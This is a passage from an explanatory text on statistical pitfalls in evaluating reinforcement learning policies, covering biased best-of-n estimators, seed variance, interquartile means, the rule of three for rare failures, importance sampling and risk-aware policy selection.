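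Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimator is too low on average whenever n is more than 1 and the scores vary. It weights each score by the chance that it is the highest of n scores drawn with replacement, so the same run can be drawn twice and a better one missed. Their correction averages the maximum over all groups of n *different* runs. The j-th lowest score is the highest in C(j − 1, n − 1) of the C(B, n) possible groups, so its weight is C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

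Suppose five runs scored 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, with a mean of 40. Among the ten possible pairs, the higher score is 20 in one, 30 in two, 40 in three and 100 in four, so the expected best of two is (20 + 60 + 120 + 400)/10 = 60. If the pairs are drawn with replacement, the five scores have weights of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the estimate is 56.

| Runs to choose from (n) | Dodge and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
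|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 56 | 60 |
| 3 | 66.4 | 75 |
| 4 | 73.9 | 88 |
| 5 | 79.5 | 100 |

The correction removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. For n = 5, the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed, which is the number Birattari and Dorigo objected to. Even the estimate for n = 2 depends heavily on one run, and would drop from 60 to 33 without the score of 100. Either curve is most useful when n is well below the number of runs used to estimate it.

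Tang and colleagues show how the bias can reverse a conclusion. They fitted smooth distributions to the scores of real document classifiers, treated those distributions as the truth, and drew simulated experiments from them. With 25 tries per method, the estimator of Dodge and colleagues put the wrong one of two networks ahead, on average, for every n from 20 to 25. Tang and colleagues also tested the bootstrap, the usual way to compute a margin of error, which repeatedly resamples the observed scores. With 50 tries, the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true expected best only about 70% of the time by n = 20. Resampling can't produce a score higher than the best one observed, although a continuous distribution always has some chance of producing one.

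Both estimators predict the best *score* that n tries will yield, so neither removes evaluation luck.

The 50 scores that Mnih and colleagues plotted for each game are enough to draw such a curve for A3C, starting from the average over random learning rates. Their five DQN runs would give a curve that stops at n = 5 and shows only the effect of the seed, because all five used the same learning rate. The count of five also leaves out any earlier runs used to tune that rate. Comparing the two algorithms at equal budgets would require training DQN with randomly drawn learning rates as well.

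## Repeating identical training runs: HalfCheetah and Atari 100k

In the A3C comparison, selection favoured one side. But even without selection, two groups of training runs with the same algorithm and settings can look different by chance if each group has only a few runs.

### Ten runs of one algorithm

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged body that earns reward for running forwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* reports ten training runs on it with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The runs had the same hyperparameters and differed only in their seeds. The researchers split them into two groups of five and plotted the average learning curve of each group. The curves looked like the work of two different algorithms. A t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the noise to be expected in it, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.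 The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large between groups that don't really differ, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. Both figures are averages over the whole training curve. (In a single test of five runs against five, a t of −9.09 would mean a p-value of about 0.00002.)

There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and one of them puts the five best runs against the five worst, so it matters how the researchers chose their split. They divided the runs at random, according to the paper's supplement, which doesn't specify whether they drew one split or several. They did this for two algorithms on two simulated bodies, so the result in the main text is one of four. If about 5% of random splits give a significant difference, the chance that at least one of four does is 19%. A p-value as low as 0.0016 should be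 much rarer, but it exaggerates how unusual the split was, because even the most lopsided split has a 1 in 126 (0.8%) chance of being drawn.

The experiment therefore proves that identical groups can differ this much, but it doesn't show that they often do. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often it happens in *How Many Random Seeds?*, using 42 runs of DDPG on HalfCheetah. DDPG learns to predict the return that follows each action and shifts its policy towards actions with high predictions. They repeatedly drew two random groups from the 42 runs and tested for a difference, knowing that none existed. With five runs per group, a t-test found a significant difference slightly more than 5% of the time, and a bootstrap test did so about 10% of the time. In another example, they compared five runs each of two supposedly different algorithms and got a p-value of 0.031, although both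 algorithms were DDPG.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* also gives returns averaged over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals. ACKTR is the relative of A3C described earlier, PPO is a simpler relative of TRPO, and Hopper is a simulated one-legged body.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 1,632 (608 to 2,370) |
| ACKTR | 3,889 (2,288 to 5,132) | 2,547 (1,876 to 3,218) |
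| PPO | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,166) | 2,716 (2,589 to 2,848) |
| TRPO | 1,255 (1,000 to 1,465) | 2,965 (2,855 to 3,076) |

On HalfCheetah, DDPG beat ACKTR by more than 1,100 points on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10). On Hopper, TRPO's interval is only about 220 points wide, so five runs are quite informative. The researchers checked this by raising every score by 25% and simulating comparisons with the original scores. Every simulated comparison detected the improvement for TRPO on Hopper, but none did for DDPG on HalfCheetah.

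The intervals in the table are probably too narrow. They come from the bootstrap, which only resamples the observed scores, and five scores rarely cover the full range of training outcomes. Even when scores follow a bell curve, a bootstrap interval from five runs is about a third narrower than one from a t-test. Colas and colleagues advise against using a bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

Differences in implementation, as well as in seeds, can lead two papers to report different results for the same algorithm. With the same network design, three public implementations of TRPO averaged 205, 834 and 1,939 on HalfCheetah.

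### How many runs a comparison needs

Researchers can use *power analysis* to calculate in advance how many runs they need to avoid both false differences and missed ones. The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

Suppose the scores of both algorithms have the same standard deviation from run to run, and the true difference between the algorithms is d of these standard deviations. With n runs each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. So d must equal 2.80 × √(2/n), which gives

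n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 runs per algorithm, half a standard deviation about 63, and a quarter about 250. An exact calculation for the t-test adds about one run. Testing each policy for longer helps only if much of the standard deviation comes from luck in evaluation.

Colas and colleagues give 17 runs for detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, while this formula gives 20. Their number is lower because they use a one-sided test, which needs fewer runs to detect an improvement.

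They also work through a real comparison between two ways of making DDPG explore on HalfCheetah: adding noise to its actions or to its network's weights. Five runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, and the t-test found no significant difference. According to the power analysis, a real difference of that size had a 51% chance of going undetected with five runs, but only 19% with ten. With ten runs of each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

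The weak point in this method is the standard deviation, which the researcher has to estimate from a pilot study. With five pilot runs, an estimate 40% too low is not unusual. In the example of 0.9 standard deviations, that error would lead the researcher to plan for 7 runs instead of 17. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most published experiments use, and then more runs in the main experiment than the calculation suggests.

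The winner's curse also affects comparisons between algorithms when there are too few runs. With five runs per algorithm, the observed difference must be about 1.5 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true difference is half a standard deviation, a test will detect it only about 11% of the time, and when it does, the reported improvement will be about three times the true difference. A researcher who tries many small modifications with five runs each and publishes the significant ones is selecting the highest-scoring methods, just as someone who keeps the best of many training runs selects the highest-scoring policies.

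### A hundred runs of five Atari algorithms

Atari 100k is a set of 26 video games on which an algorithm may train for only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Most papers that used it reported three or five runs per game. One reason is computing time. Five full-length training runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor.

Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each of the 26 games. Each run's score was its average over 100 test episodes after training. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to show what a paper with five or ten runs could have reported by chance.

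Papers on this benchmark usually give one number for each algorithm. They average the runs on each game, rescale the result so that random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, and take the median over the 26 games. The redrawn medians varied widely. The published medians came without any margin of error, and some were far above or below the expected value. OTR's published median was higher than DER's, but judging from the 100 runs, DER may be the better algorithm.

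These medians are biased as well as noisy. Suppose an algorithm's true means on three games are 20, 20 and 90, and luck is equally likely to move each of the first two averages up or down by 10. The third game always scores highest, so taking the median selects the luckier of the other two. The median is 30 three quarters of the time and 10 otherwise, which averages 25, although the true median is 20. With other scores, the bias can be downward. For SPR, using 5 runs instead of 100 changed the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average improvement over a version of DrQ.

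Agarwal and colleagues found that 20 or 30 runs, which many researchers consider plenty, still leave a wide margin of error in the median. They estimated that 50 to 100 are needed. They also compared SPR with an imaginary algorithm whose scores were higher by a fixed percentage. Reliably detecting a 25% improvement in the median took 25 runs, and a 10% improvement took 100. When they compared SPR with itself, the results could still differ by up to 20% with 100 runs on each side.

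The difference between scores under CURL's best-of-ten rule, described earlier, and the usual scores at the end of training was larger than the real difference between CURL and DER. With 100 runs of each algorithm scored by the same rule, DER was clearly better.

Keeping the best policy seen during training is reasonable as long as its reported score comes from a fresh evaluation. In their study of how to choose among the policies of one run, Echevarrieta and colleagues estimated each policy's true mean from 500 starting positions that the selection had not used. Because test episodes use up time that could have gone into training, they compared the chosen policy with the best one that training would have reached in the same total time.

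Agarwal and colleagues also found that, on six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were meant to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, several published improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the algorithms they were compared with on a randomly chosen game.

### The interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap

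Since few researchers can do 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues looked for a summary statistic that is more informative with only three to ten. They recommend the *interquartile mean*. To calculate it, a researcher pools the scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

Suppose an algorithm has two runs on each of four games:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
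|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 510 | 295 |

The eight scores in order are 0, 10, 20, 40, 50, 80, 90 and 510. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle four, which is 47.5. The ordinary mean is 100, mostly because of the 510 from one run on game D. If that run had scored 5,100, the ordinary mean would be 674 and the interquartile mean would still be 47.5. The median of the four game averages is 50. The extreme run doesn't affect it either, but it depends on only two of the games.

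The *stratified bootstrap* gives a margin of error for such a summary. It draws two scores at random from each game, whereas an ordinary bootstrap draws from the whole table and could take five scores from game D and none from game A. One stratified draw might give 10 and 10 for game A, 20 and 40 for B, 50 and 50 for C, and 80 and 510 for D, with an interquartile mean of 40. Another might give 0 and 10, 40 and 40, 90 and 90, and 80 and 80, with an interquartile mean of 60. A computer repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the interquartile means, which in this example is 35 to 62.5.

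Two runs per game are too few to trust such an interval. To find out how many are enough, Agarwal and colleagues made 200 runs of DER, drew small sets from them, and counted how often the interval from a small set contained the value from all 200. The 95% intervals were about right with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The method needs fewer runs per game than Colas and colleagues advise because it pools 26 games, so ten runs per game give 260 scores. The advice still holds for a single game. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for one game need at least 20 to 30 runs, and that even 30 are too few for many of the games. In the slides of their conference talk, *Deep RL at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), they rule out the bootstrap for a single task with five runs or fewer.

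Colas and colleagues want researchers to test every claimed improvement for significance, whereas Agarwal and colleagues would rather drop significance tests, because the tests reduce a result to a yes or no that readers often misunderstand. For example, SPR's advantage over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs. A reader might have concluded that SPR was no better, but more runs showed that it was.

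The interquartile mean is much steadier than the median. For SPR, its expected value differed by only 0.006 between 3 runs and 100, compared with 0.05 for the median. But it discards the worst quarter of the scores. In the example, the algorithm could score 0 on game A every time without changing the result. The interquartile mean is therefore a poor guide for anyone worried about failed runs. Agarwal and colleagues suggest other summaries for such purposes, including the average of the worst quarter.

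### Why fixing the seeds does not help

Having everyone use the same seeds does not make comparisons between algorithms more reliable. Rerunning seeds 1 to 5 and getting the same five scores shows nothing about seed 6, and users of the algorithm will train with other seeds, on other machines and often on other tasks. Agarwal and colleagues add that a fixed set of seeds may happen to suit one algorithm better than another. There is also no good answer to the question, raised in the slides, of why anyone should prefer one set over another. A fixed seed is useful for finding bugs, because a programmer can repeat a run and reproduce the failure.

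Using the same seeds for two algorithms can make a comparison more precise if seeds that give one algorithm a high score also tend to give the other a high score, because the shared luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. But when Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. Graphics processors do not always carry out calculations in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that training can magnify until the runs have little in common. Since a seed doesn't reliably have the same effect on one algorithm, it can't be expected to cancel luck between two different ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* used the same five seeds throughout its main experiments, and its confidence intervals are still wide.

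### How large the spread is in recent work

Some newer algorithms have reduced the problem but not removed it. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC, another widely used algorithm, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. On 48 of these tasks they also ran TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which plan using a learned model of the environment. A run's score was its average return over all of training, so evaluation luck has little effect on it. However, a run that learned slowly scores low even if its final policy is good.

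Spread here is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 100 runs, as a share of the range of possible scores. Runs that all fail have almost no spread, so the second column excludes tasks on which any of the four algorithms did badly even in its good runs, leaving 21 tasks. The other columns are averages over all 48 tasks, as a percentage of the maximum score.

| Algorithm | Spread | 5th percentile run | Median run | 95th percentile run |
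|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29% | 21% | 29% | 35% |
| SAC | 20% | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| TD-MPC | 12% | 34% | 40% | 43% |
| TD-MPC2 | 18% | 33% | 41% | 45% |

On average, a poor run of TD-MPC did about as well as a very good run of SAC. TD-MPC also needed only 500,000 steps of experience, compared with 1 million for SAC and 10 million for PPO. But TD-MPC's spread is still more than twice the 5% that Tanaka and Mahmood consider acceptable, a figure they took from their own experiments with image classifiers.

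Averages also don't show how uneven the runs can be. On a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of PPO's runs failed. Graphs commonly show spread as a band one standard deviation above and below the mean, but here the band did not include the failed runs. Only about a third of the score distributions for PPO and SAC were compatible with a bell curve, so the 16 and 63 runs from the power analysis are rough guides.

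Normalising the signals inside the network, one of the modifications Bjorck and colleagues had made, narrowed PPO's spread considerably, but it mostly left SAC's spread unchanged or increased it.

Two algorithms can be easy to compare even when the spread between runs is large. On five Atari games, Tanaka and Mahmood found similar spreads for DQN (17%) and Rainbow (14%), a later algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN. But Rainbow's 5th percentile run averaged 49%, while DQN's 95th percentile run averaged 28%. With a gap that large, a few runs would be enough to tell which is better.

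Seed variance can also be small. Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, studied four algorithms that learn from a fixed set of recordings instead of exploring. The simulated tasks were navigating two mazes with a four-legged robot and handling objects with a robot arm. They trained 64 combinations of hyperparameters with five seeds each. Averaged over the combinations, the variance in success rate between seeds was between 0.001 and 0.006, or a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. Some of this is evaluation luck, since each success rate comes from a limited number of test episodes.

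The figure is low partly because every run learned from the same recordings, so no run could fall behind because of unlucky early exploration. Training also had four phases, and all runs restarted from the same saved policy at the start of each new phase. In the final phase, the seeds affected only the order of the recordings and the choice of practice goals. Runs with different initial weights and no resets could differ more.

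In this setting, the choice of hyperparameters mattered far more than the seed. In the smaller maze, the best of the 64 combinations for the GCIQL algorithm succeeded 70% of the time, while the average combination succeeded 34%. Only two of the 64 came within a tenth of the best.

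## Choosing one trained policy: Atari score distributions and rare failures

Comparisons of algorithms average over many training runs, but someone who deploys a single policy is affected by how much its returns vary between episodes and how bad its worst episodes are.

### How 150 trained policies scored

Clary and colleagues measured this variation on Atari games. They trained A2C, ACKTR and PPO on Beam Rider, Breakout, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, with ten seeds for each combination, and had each of the 150 trained policies play 100 games. A single policy's scores often varied widely, even without the randomly repeated actions that researchers often add to make Atari less predictable.

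Breakout scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the game's first level. The average was 209.3, with a standard error of 3.2. If that standard error comes from all 1,000 games of the ten policies, the standard deviation of single-game scores was about 100 points, so scores of 110 and 310 would both be ordinary.

A2C's scores on Q\*bert had two peaks, even for a single trained policy. The average of 2,425 was among the least common results, so it was a poor prediction of the score in a typical game. ACKTR and PPO did not produce two peaks on Q\*bert, so the game is probably not the cause.

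When Clary and colleagues pooled the scores of ten Space Invaders policies, the distribution had two peaks, which suggests that some of the policies were really better than others. In another set, all ten policies had much the same score distribution, so any differences in their averages after a few games each would be due to chance. Suppose ten Breakout policies are equally good and single games have a standard deviation of 100 points. After five games each, the top policy will lead the average by about 69 points, and after 100 games each by about 15. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) reports that, on simulated control tasks, the success of its selection method depended on how the variance between policies compared with the variance of one policy's returns.

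According to Clary and colleagues, most researchers keep the policy with the highest average score, and a few keep the one with the highest single score. Both rules favour variable policies, the second much more strongly. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with policy A averaging 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and policy B averaging 90 with a standard deviation of 30. After one game each, the two rules are the same, and B wins 38% of the time. The average becomes a better guide with more testing, picking B 24% of the time after five games each and less than 0.1% of the time after 100. The highest single score becomes a worse guide, and after 100 games it picks B practically every time, because A's best game is around 125 and B's is around 165.

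Clary and colleagues did not measure how often either rule picks a worse policy. Their distributions show only that this could happen on these games. They recommend publishing the whole distribution of scores, which takes little compute compared with training.

### Measuring the width and the tail

Chan and colleagues propose two numbers to describe a fixed policy's returns. The *interquartile range* is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst episodes, for example the worst tenth.

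The ledge policy in the maze shows why a developer needs both measures. It returns 90 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise. Its 25th and 75th percentiles are both 90, so its interquartile range is zero, the same as for the safe policy that always returns 80. But the average of its worst tenth is −10, compared with 80 for the safe policy.

Chan and colleagues applied these measures to five algorithms controlling simulated bodies, with 30 training runs per task. They tested the last policy from each run for 30 episodes. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, but their trained policies did relatively poorly on both width and tail risk. The measures were relative to each algorithm's median return, so the greater room for higher scores to vary does not fully explain this result.

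These results rank algorithms, but a developer can calculate the same statistics for each candidate policy. The lower tail of a policy's scores is harder to measure than their spread, because the worst tenth of a 30-episode test is only three episodes.

### A policy that fails once in a hundred episodes

Suppose a policy earns 11 in 99% of episodes and loses 1,000 in the rest. Its true mean is 0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.89, far below the mean of a policy that earns a steady 10. But in a test of 20 episodes, it has a 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% chance of never failing, in which case it averages 11 and beats the steady policy.

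One failure in n episodes lowers the risky policy's average to 11 − 1,011/n, which is below the steady policy's 10 if the test has fewer than 1,011 episodes. In a test that short, the risky policy beats the steady one only if it never fails. The table gives the chance that one risky policy completes the test without failing, and the chance that at least one of ten does.

| Episodes per policy | One policy looks clean | At least one of ten looks clean |
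|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 200 | 13% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 40% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.04% |

Testing a policy for a hundred episodes reveals its fault 63% of the time, but a developer choosing among ten such policies will almost certainly have at least one whose fault went undetected.

The gambling policies in the earlier example usually show mixed results after a few episodes, but these policies show no sign of risk before they fail. Shrinkage does not help, because the scores in a record without failures have no spread, even though the true standard deviation is about 101.

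### The rule of three

A simple rule tells the developer how much a clean record proves. If a policy fails with probability p, independently in each episode, the chance of no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Failure rates above 3/n would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the developer can rule them out with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

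Twenty episodes without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 15%. In the example, the risky policy would be better than the steady one if it failed less than once in 1,011 episodes. The developer would need about 3,000 episodes without a failure to establish that.

The rule applies to a policy that the developer picked before the test. Testing ten policies and keeping one with a clean record makes a lucky pass more likely. As the table shows, a policy with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of completing 300 episodes without a failure, but the chance that at least one of ten such policies does so is 40%. The Bonferroni adjustment described earlier allows each of the ten policies only a 0.5% chance of passing by luck, which replaces 3/n with 5.3/n. For 50 policies, it becomes 6.9/n.

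The test episodes also have to resemble the conditions of use. A walking robot that completes ten thousand episodes on dry ground without a failure may still fail often on ice.

### Rare falls of a simulated humanoid

Some trained policies fail so rarely that testing them takes longer than training them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that has to stand without falling and a simulated car that has to avoid hitting walls. They trained five agents for each task. The median humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, after training for about 275,000. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 ordinary episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. (With 220,000 episodes, the chance of seeing none is about 13.5%. An appendix to the paper puts the chance at more than 50%, which is a slip.)

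Uesato and colleagues looked for failures under the starting conditions most likely to produce them. Each humanoid episode starts from a different standing pose, and each driving episode has a different track. The researchers trained a neural network to predict from these conditions whether the agent would fail. The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records of earlier versions from the same training run, which failed more often. This works if the final agent fails in the same kinds of situation as the earlier versions.

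To find a failure, they drew 10,000 random poses, started the humanoid from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. The median agent fell after 33 episodes. Ordinary testing would take about 77 hours to find a fall, whereas the guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. For the car, the guided search reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure from 1,000 to 5.

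A simpler method, rerunning the starting poses that had caused failures during training, took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the median humanoid. It found none for one of the five humanoids, which had learned to handle all of those poses but still failed from others.

Finding a failure does not show how common failures are, because the tester has deliberately chosen difficult cases. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each result. Suppose 1% of starting poses are risky, and the humanoid falls from those once in a thousand episodes and never from the others. The true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so 10,000 ordinary episodes will probably contain no falls. If the tester starts half of the 10,000 episodes from risky poses, the humanoid will fall about five times. Risky poses are then 50 times as common as in ordinary use, so each fall counts as one fiftieth. The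 five falls count as 0.1 falls in 10,000 episodes, which equals the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes with this method to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 for ordinary testing.

Uesato and colleagues also used guided testing to look for the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid policy, saved at even intervals during training. Under ordinary testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so a developer could only pick one of those 36 at random. Guided testing picked a policy that was more than three times as reliable. The researchers checked the choice by running each policy for 160,000 ordinary episodes, in which two policies never fell. They call their result conservative because they assigned those two a failure rate of 1 in 160,000 instead of zero. By the rule of three, however,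 160,000 episodes without a fall only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 53,000.

Reliability did not rise steadily during training, and the last of the 50 versions was not among the safest. One default that Echevarrieta and colleagues examined is to return the last policy. This is especially risky when failures are rare, because ordinary test episodes are unlikely to reveal a decline in reliability.

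### What newer methods add

The humanoid's tester controlled only the start of each episode. In many real tasks, random events occur throughout the episode, such as gusts of wind that push a drone off course. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes a method that makes harmful disturbances more likely at every step, depending on the system's state. The weight of an episode is then the product of the weights of all its steps. In a test on a controller that balances a pendulum, 200 ordinary simulations were all safe, while 200 guided ones included failures in both directions. The method needs a score for how close each episode came to failing, whereas Uesato and colleagues knew only whether each episode failed.

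*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to language models that solve simple mathematical word problems. If a model fails once in 100,000 questions, estimating its failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 10 million random questions. Kim and colleagues found that failures cluster around particular values. For example, 82% of one model's failures on one type of problem involved the fraction 2/7. They started with random questions and, over several rounds, shifted the sampling towards values that had caused failures. In the best case, they needed 156 times fewer questions than with random sampling. On one type of problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. They left out combinations of model and problem type with too few observed failures, so the reduction applies to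 failures that random questions can already find. Uesato and colleagues had rejected this kind of search for their humanoid because it fell too rarely for the search to get started.

Guided testing can also miss failures. If the tester almost never samples some dangerous situation, the estimate will usually be too low, but when the situation does come up, its huge weight will make the estimate far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls this under-coverage, and the 2026 paper notes that it can happen even when the tester finds plenty of failures of other kinds. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests alongside the guided ones and using the ordinary estimate if the ordinary tests find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

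Uneven weights also make each test less informative. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, tested a real robot arm that picks up a banana. Their 50 weighted trials gave only as much information as about 12 equally weighted ones. Simulation allows much longer tests, but even these can be too short when failures are rare. Their simulated four-legged robot initially failed 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes, so ordinary testing would need about 280,000 episodes to observe the 100 failures required for a 10% standard error. They also compared failure rates over several rounds of training and reported the lowest, which they say may be optimistic because of selection (the winner's curse).

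### Choosing by mean, lower bound or worst episodes

Developers most often choose the policy with the highest average test score. For example, *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains language models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, keeps the saved version with the highest success rate on validation tasks and reports its score on separate tasks.

Two other rules account for the spread. A *lower confidence bound* subtracts a multiple of the spread from the average, and CVaR selection ranks policies by the average of their worst episodes. The table compares the three rules, using one standard deviation for the lower bound and the worst tenth of episodes for CVaR.

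| Policy | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always earns 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Earns 8 or 16 with equal chance | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Earns 11, loses 1,000 once in 100 episodes | 0.89 | −99.7 | −90.1 |
| The same risky policy, judged by 100 clean episodes | 11 | 11 | 11 |

If the developer knows the true values, all three rules reject the risky policy. The mean selects the policy that earns 8 or 16, while the other two rules select the steady one, which earns 2 points less per episode on average. Whether the steadiness is worth that loss depends on the user. Someone who runs the policy thousands of times and can tolerate occasional low scores should prefer the higher mean.

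About 37% of the time, however, the risky policy completes all hundred test episodes without a failure, and the cautious rules then do worse than the mean. They choose the risky policy because its scores show no spread and no bad episodes, while the mean still chooses the policy that earns 8 or 16. A rule that rewards consistency protects against variation seen in the test, but it can favour a policy whose failures are too rare to appear there.

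There are two kinds of lower confidence bound. The kind in the table, which Flageat and colleagues recommend, favors consistent policies. More testing makes this bound more accurate but does not reduce its penalty for variability. The other kind subtracts a multiple of the standard error, which shrinks as the test gets longer, so it guards against choosing a policy that was merely lucky in testing. After 100 episodes, the policy that earns 8 or 16 has a standard error of 0.4. Its average minus two standard errors is 11.2, so it still beats the steady policy.

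Choosing the multiple of the spread is hard. On a simulated four-legged robot with noisy movements, Flageat and colleagues' SAC policies averaged about 6,750, with a typical deviation from the median of 119. Policies from an evolution strategy trained for consistency averaged about 4,790, with a typical deviation of 0.55. The consistent policies rank higher if the multiple is above about 17. When the only noise was in the robot's starting position and normal movement, the multiple had to be above about 1,300 for them to rank higher.

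The measure of spread matters too. Flageat and colleagues use the median distance from the median because a few extreme results don't affect it. For the policy that loses 1,000 once in a hundred episodes, this measure is zero even with unlimited testing, so giving it more weight would not penalise the losses beyond their effect on the mean. The standard deviation reflects the losses, but it also penalises a policy for occasional very good episodes. CVaR avoids this by counting only bad episodes.

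Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, used CVaR to test simulated robots that should avoid hazards or keep below a speed limit. Each violation adds to an episode's cost, and the average cost should be no more than 25. A policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in ten others would pass, because its average is 10, but its worst tenth averages 100. In their experiments, one algorithm's policies had an average cost of 20 on a navigation task, but 204 in the worst tenth of episodes.

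Estimating CVaR takes more test episodes than estimating the mean because CVaR uses only the worst returns. Tetteh and Fleming tested each policy for 100 episodes, so each of their CVaR estimates uses only ten. If returns are normally distributed, the average of the worst tenth has nearly twice the standard error of the mean, and the developer needs about 3.7 times as many episodes for the same precision. Selecting the policy with the best estimated CVaR also produces a winner's curse, and the extra noise makes it larger.

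A policy can also avoid bad episodes by doing very little, so the developer has to check the return as well. On a navigation task with many hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tried four ways of penalising cost more heavily during training. The return fell almost to zero, and the cost in the worst tenth of episodes was still above 130. On most of their running and walking tasks, they found policies with a high return whose worst episodes were still safe.

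Even when caution improves the worst outcomes, it can lower the average return. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies to plan spacecraft inspections with different degrees of risk aversion. With the most cautious setting, the 10th percentile of returns rose from −1.21 to 2.42, but the average fell by about a quarter, from 8.96 to 6.66.

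None of these rules can detect a loss that has not yet occurred in testing. A developer who knows that the worst possible outcome is −1,000 can use the rule of three to account for it. After 100 clean episodes at 11 points, the failure rate could be as high as 3%, so the true mean could be as low as about −19. But the same calculation gives a lower limit of about −20 for a policy that has earned 10 in each of 100 episodes, so the developer cannot tell from these records alone which policy is safe. Watching the policies act may help, because it could show that one of them walks along an icy ledge.

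## Population-based training: copying the current leader

Population-based training (PBT) selects among policies repeatedly during training, rather than once from a finished batch. Each selection determines which weights the next stage starts from. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced PBT in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) as a way to adjust hyperparameters while a network is still learning.

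### Train, evaluate, replace, perturb

PBT trains a population of agents in parallel, where an agent is a policy together with its hyperparameters. Jaderberg and colleagues used between 10 and 80 agents for reinforcement learning. Each agent goes through the same loop:

1. Train: the agent learns in the ordinary way for one to ten million steps.
2. Evaluate: its score is the average return of its last ten training episodes.
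3. Replace: if the agent does badly compared with the others, PBT overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better agent.
4. Perturb: PBT changes the copied hyperparameters at random, for instance multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and training resumes.

At the end, PBT returns the agent with the highest score. With enough computers, the search takes no longer than a single training run, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate can change during training.

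Jaderberg and colleagues tried three replacement rules. *Truncation selection* ranks all agents and replaces each one in the bottom 20% with a copy of a random one from the top 20%. A *binary tournament* compares an agent with another chosen at random and copies the other agent if that agent scored higher. The third rule also compares an agent with a random other, but copies the other only if its average score is higher and the two agents' scores, over ten episodes each, differ significantly under Welch's t-test, a version of the t-test that allows for unequal variances.

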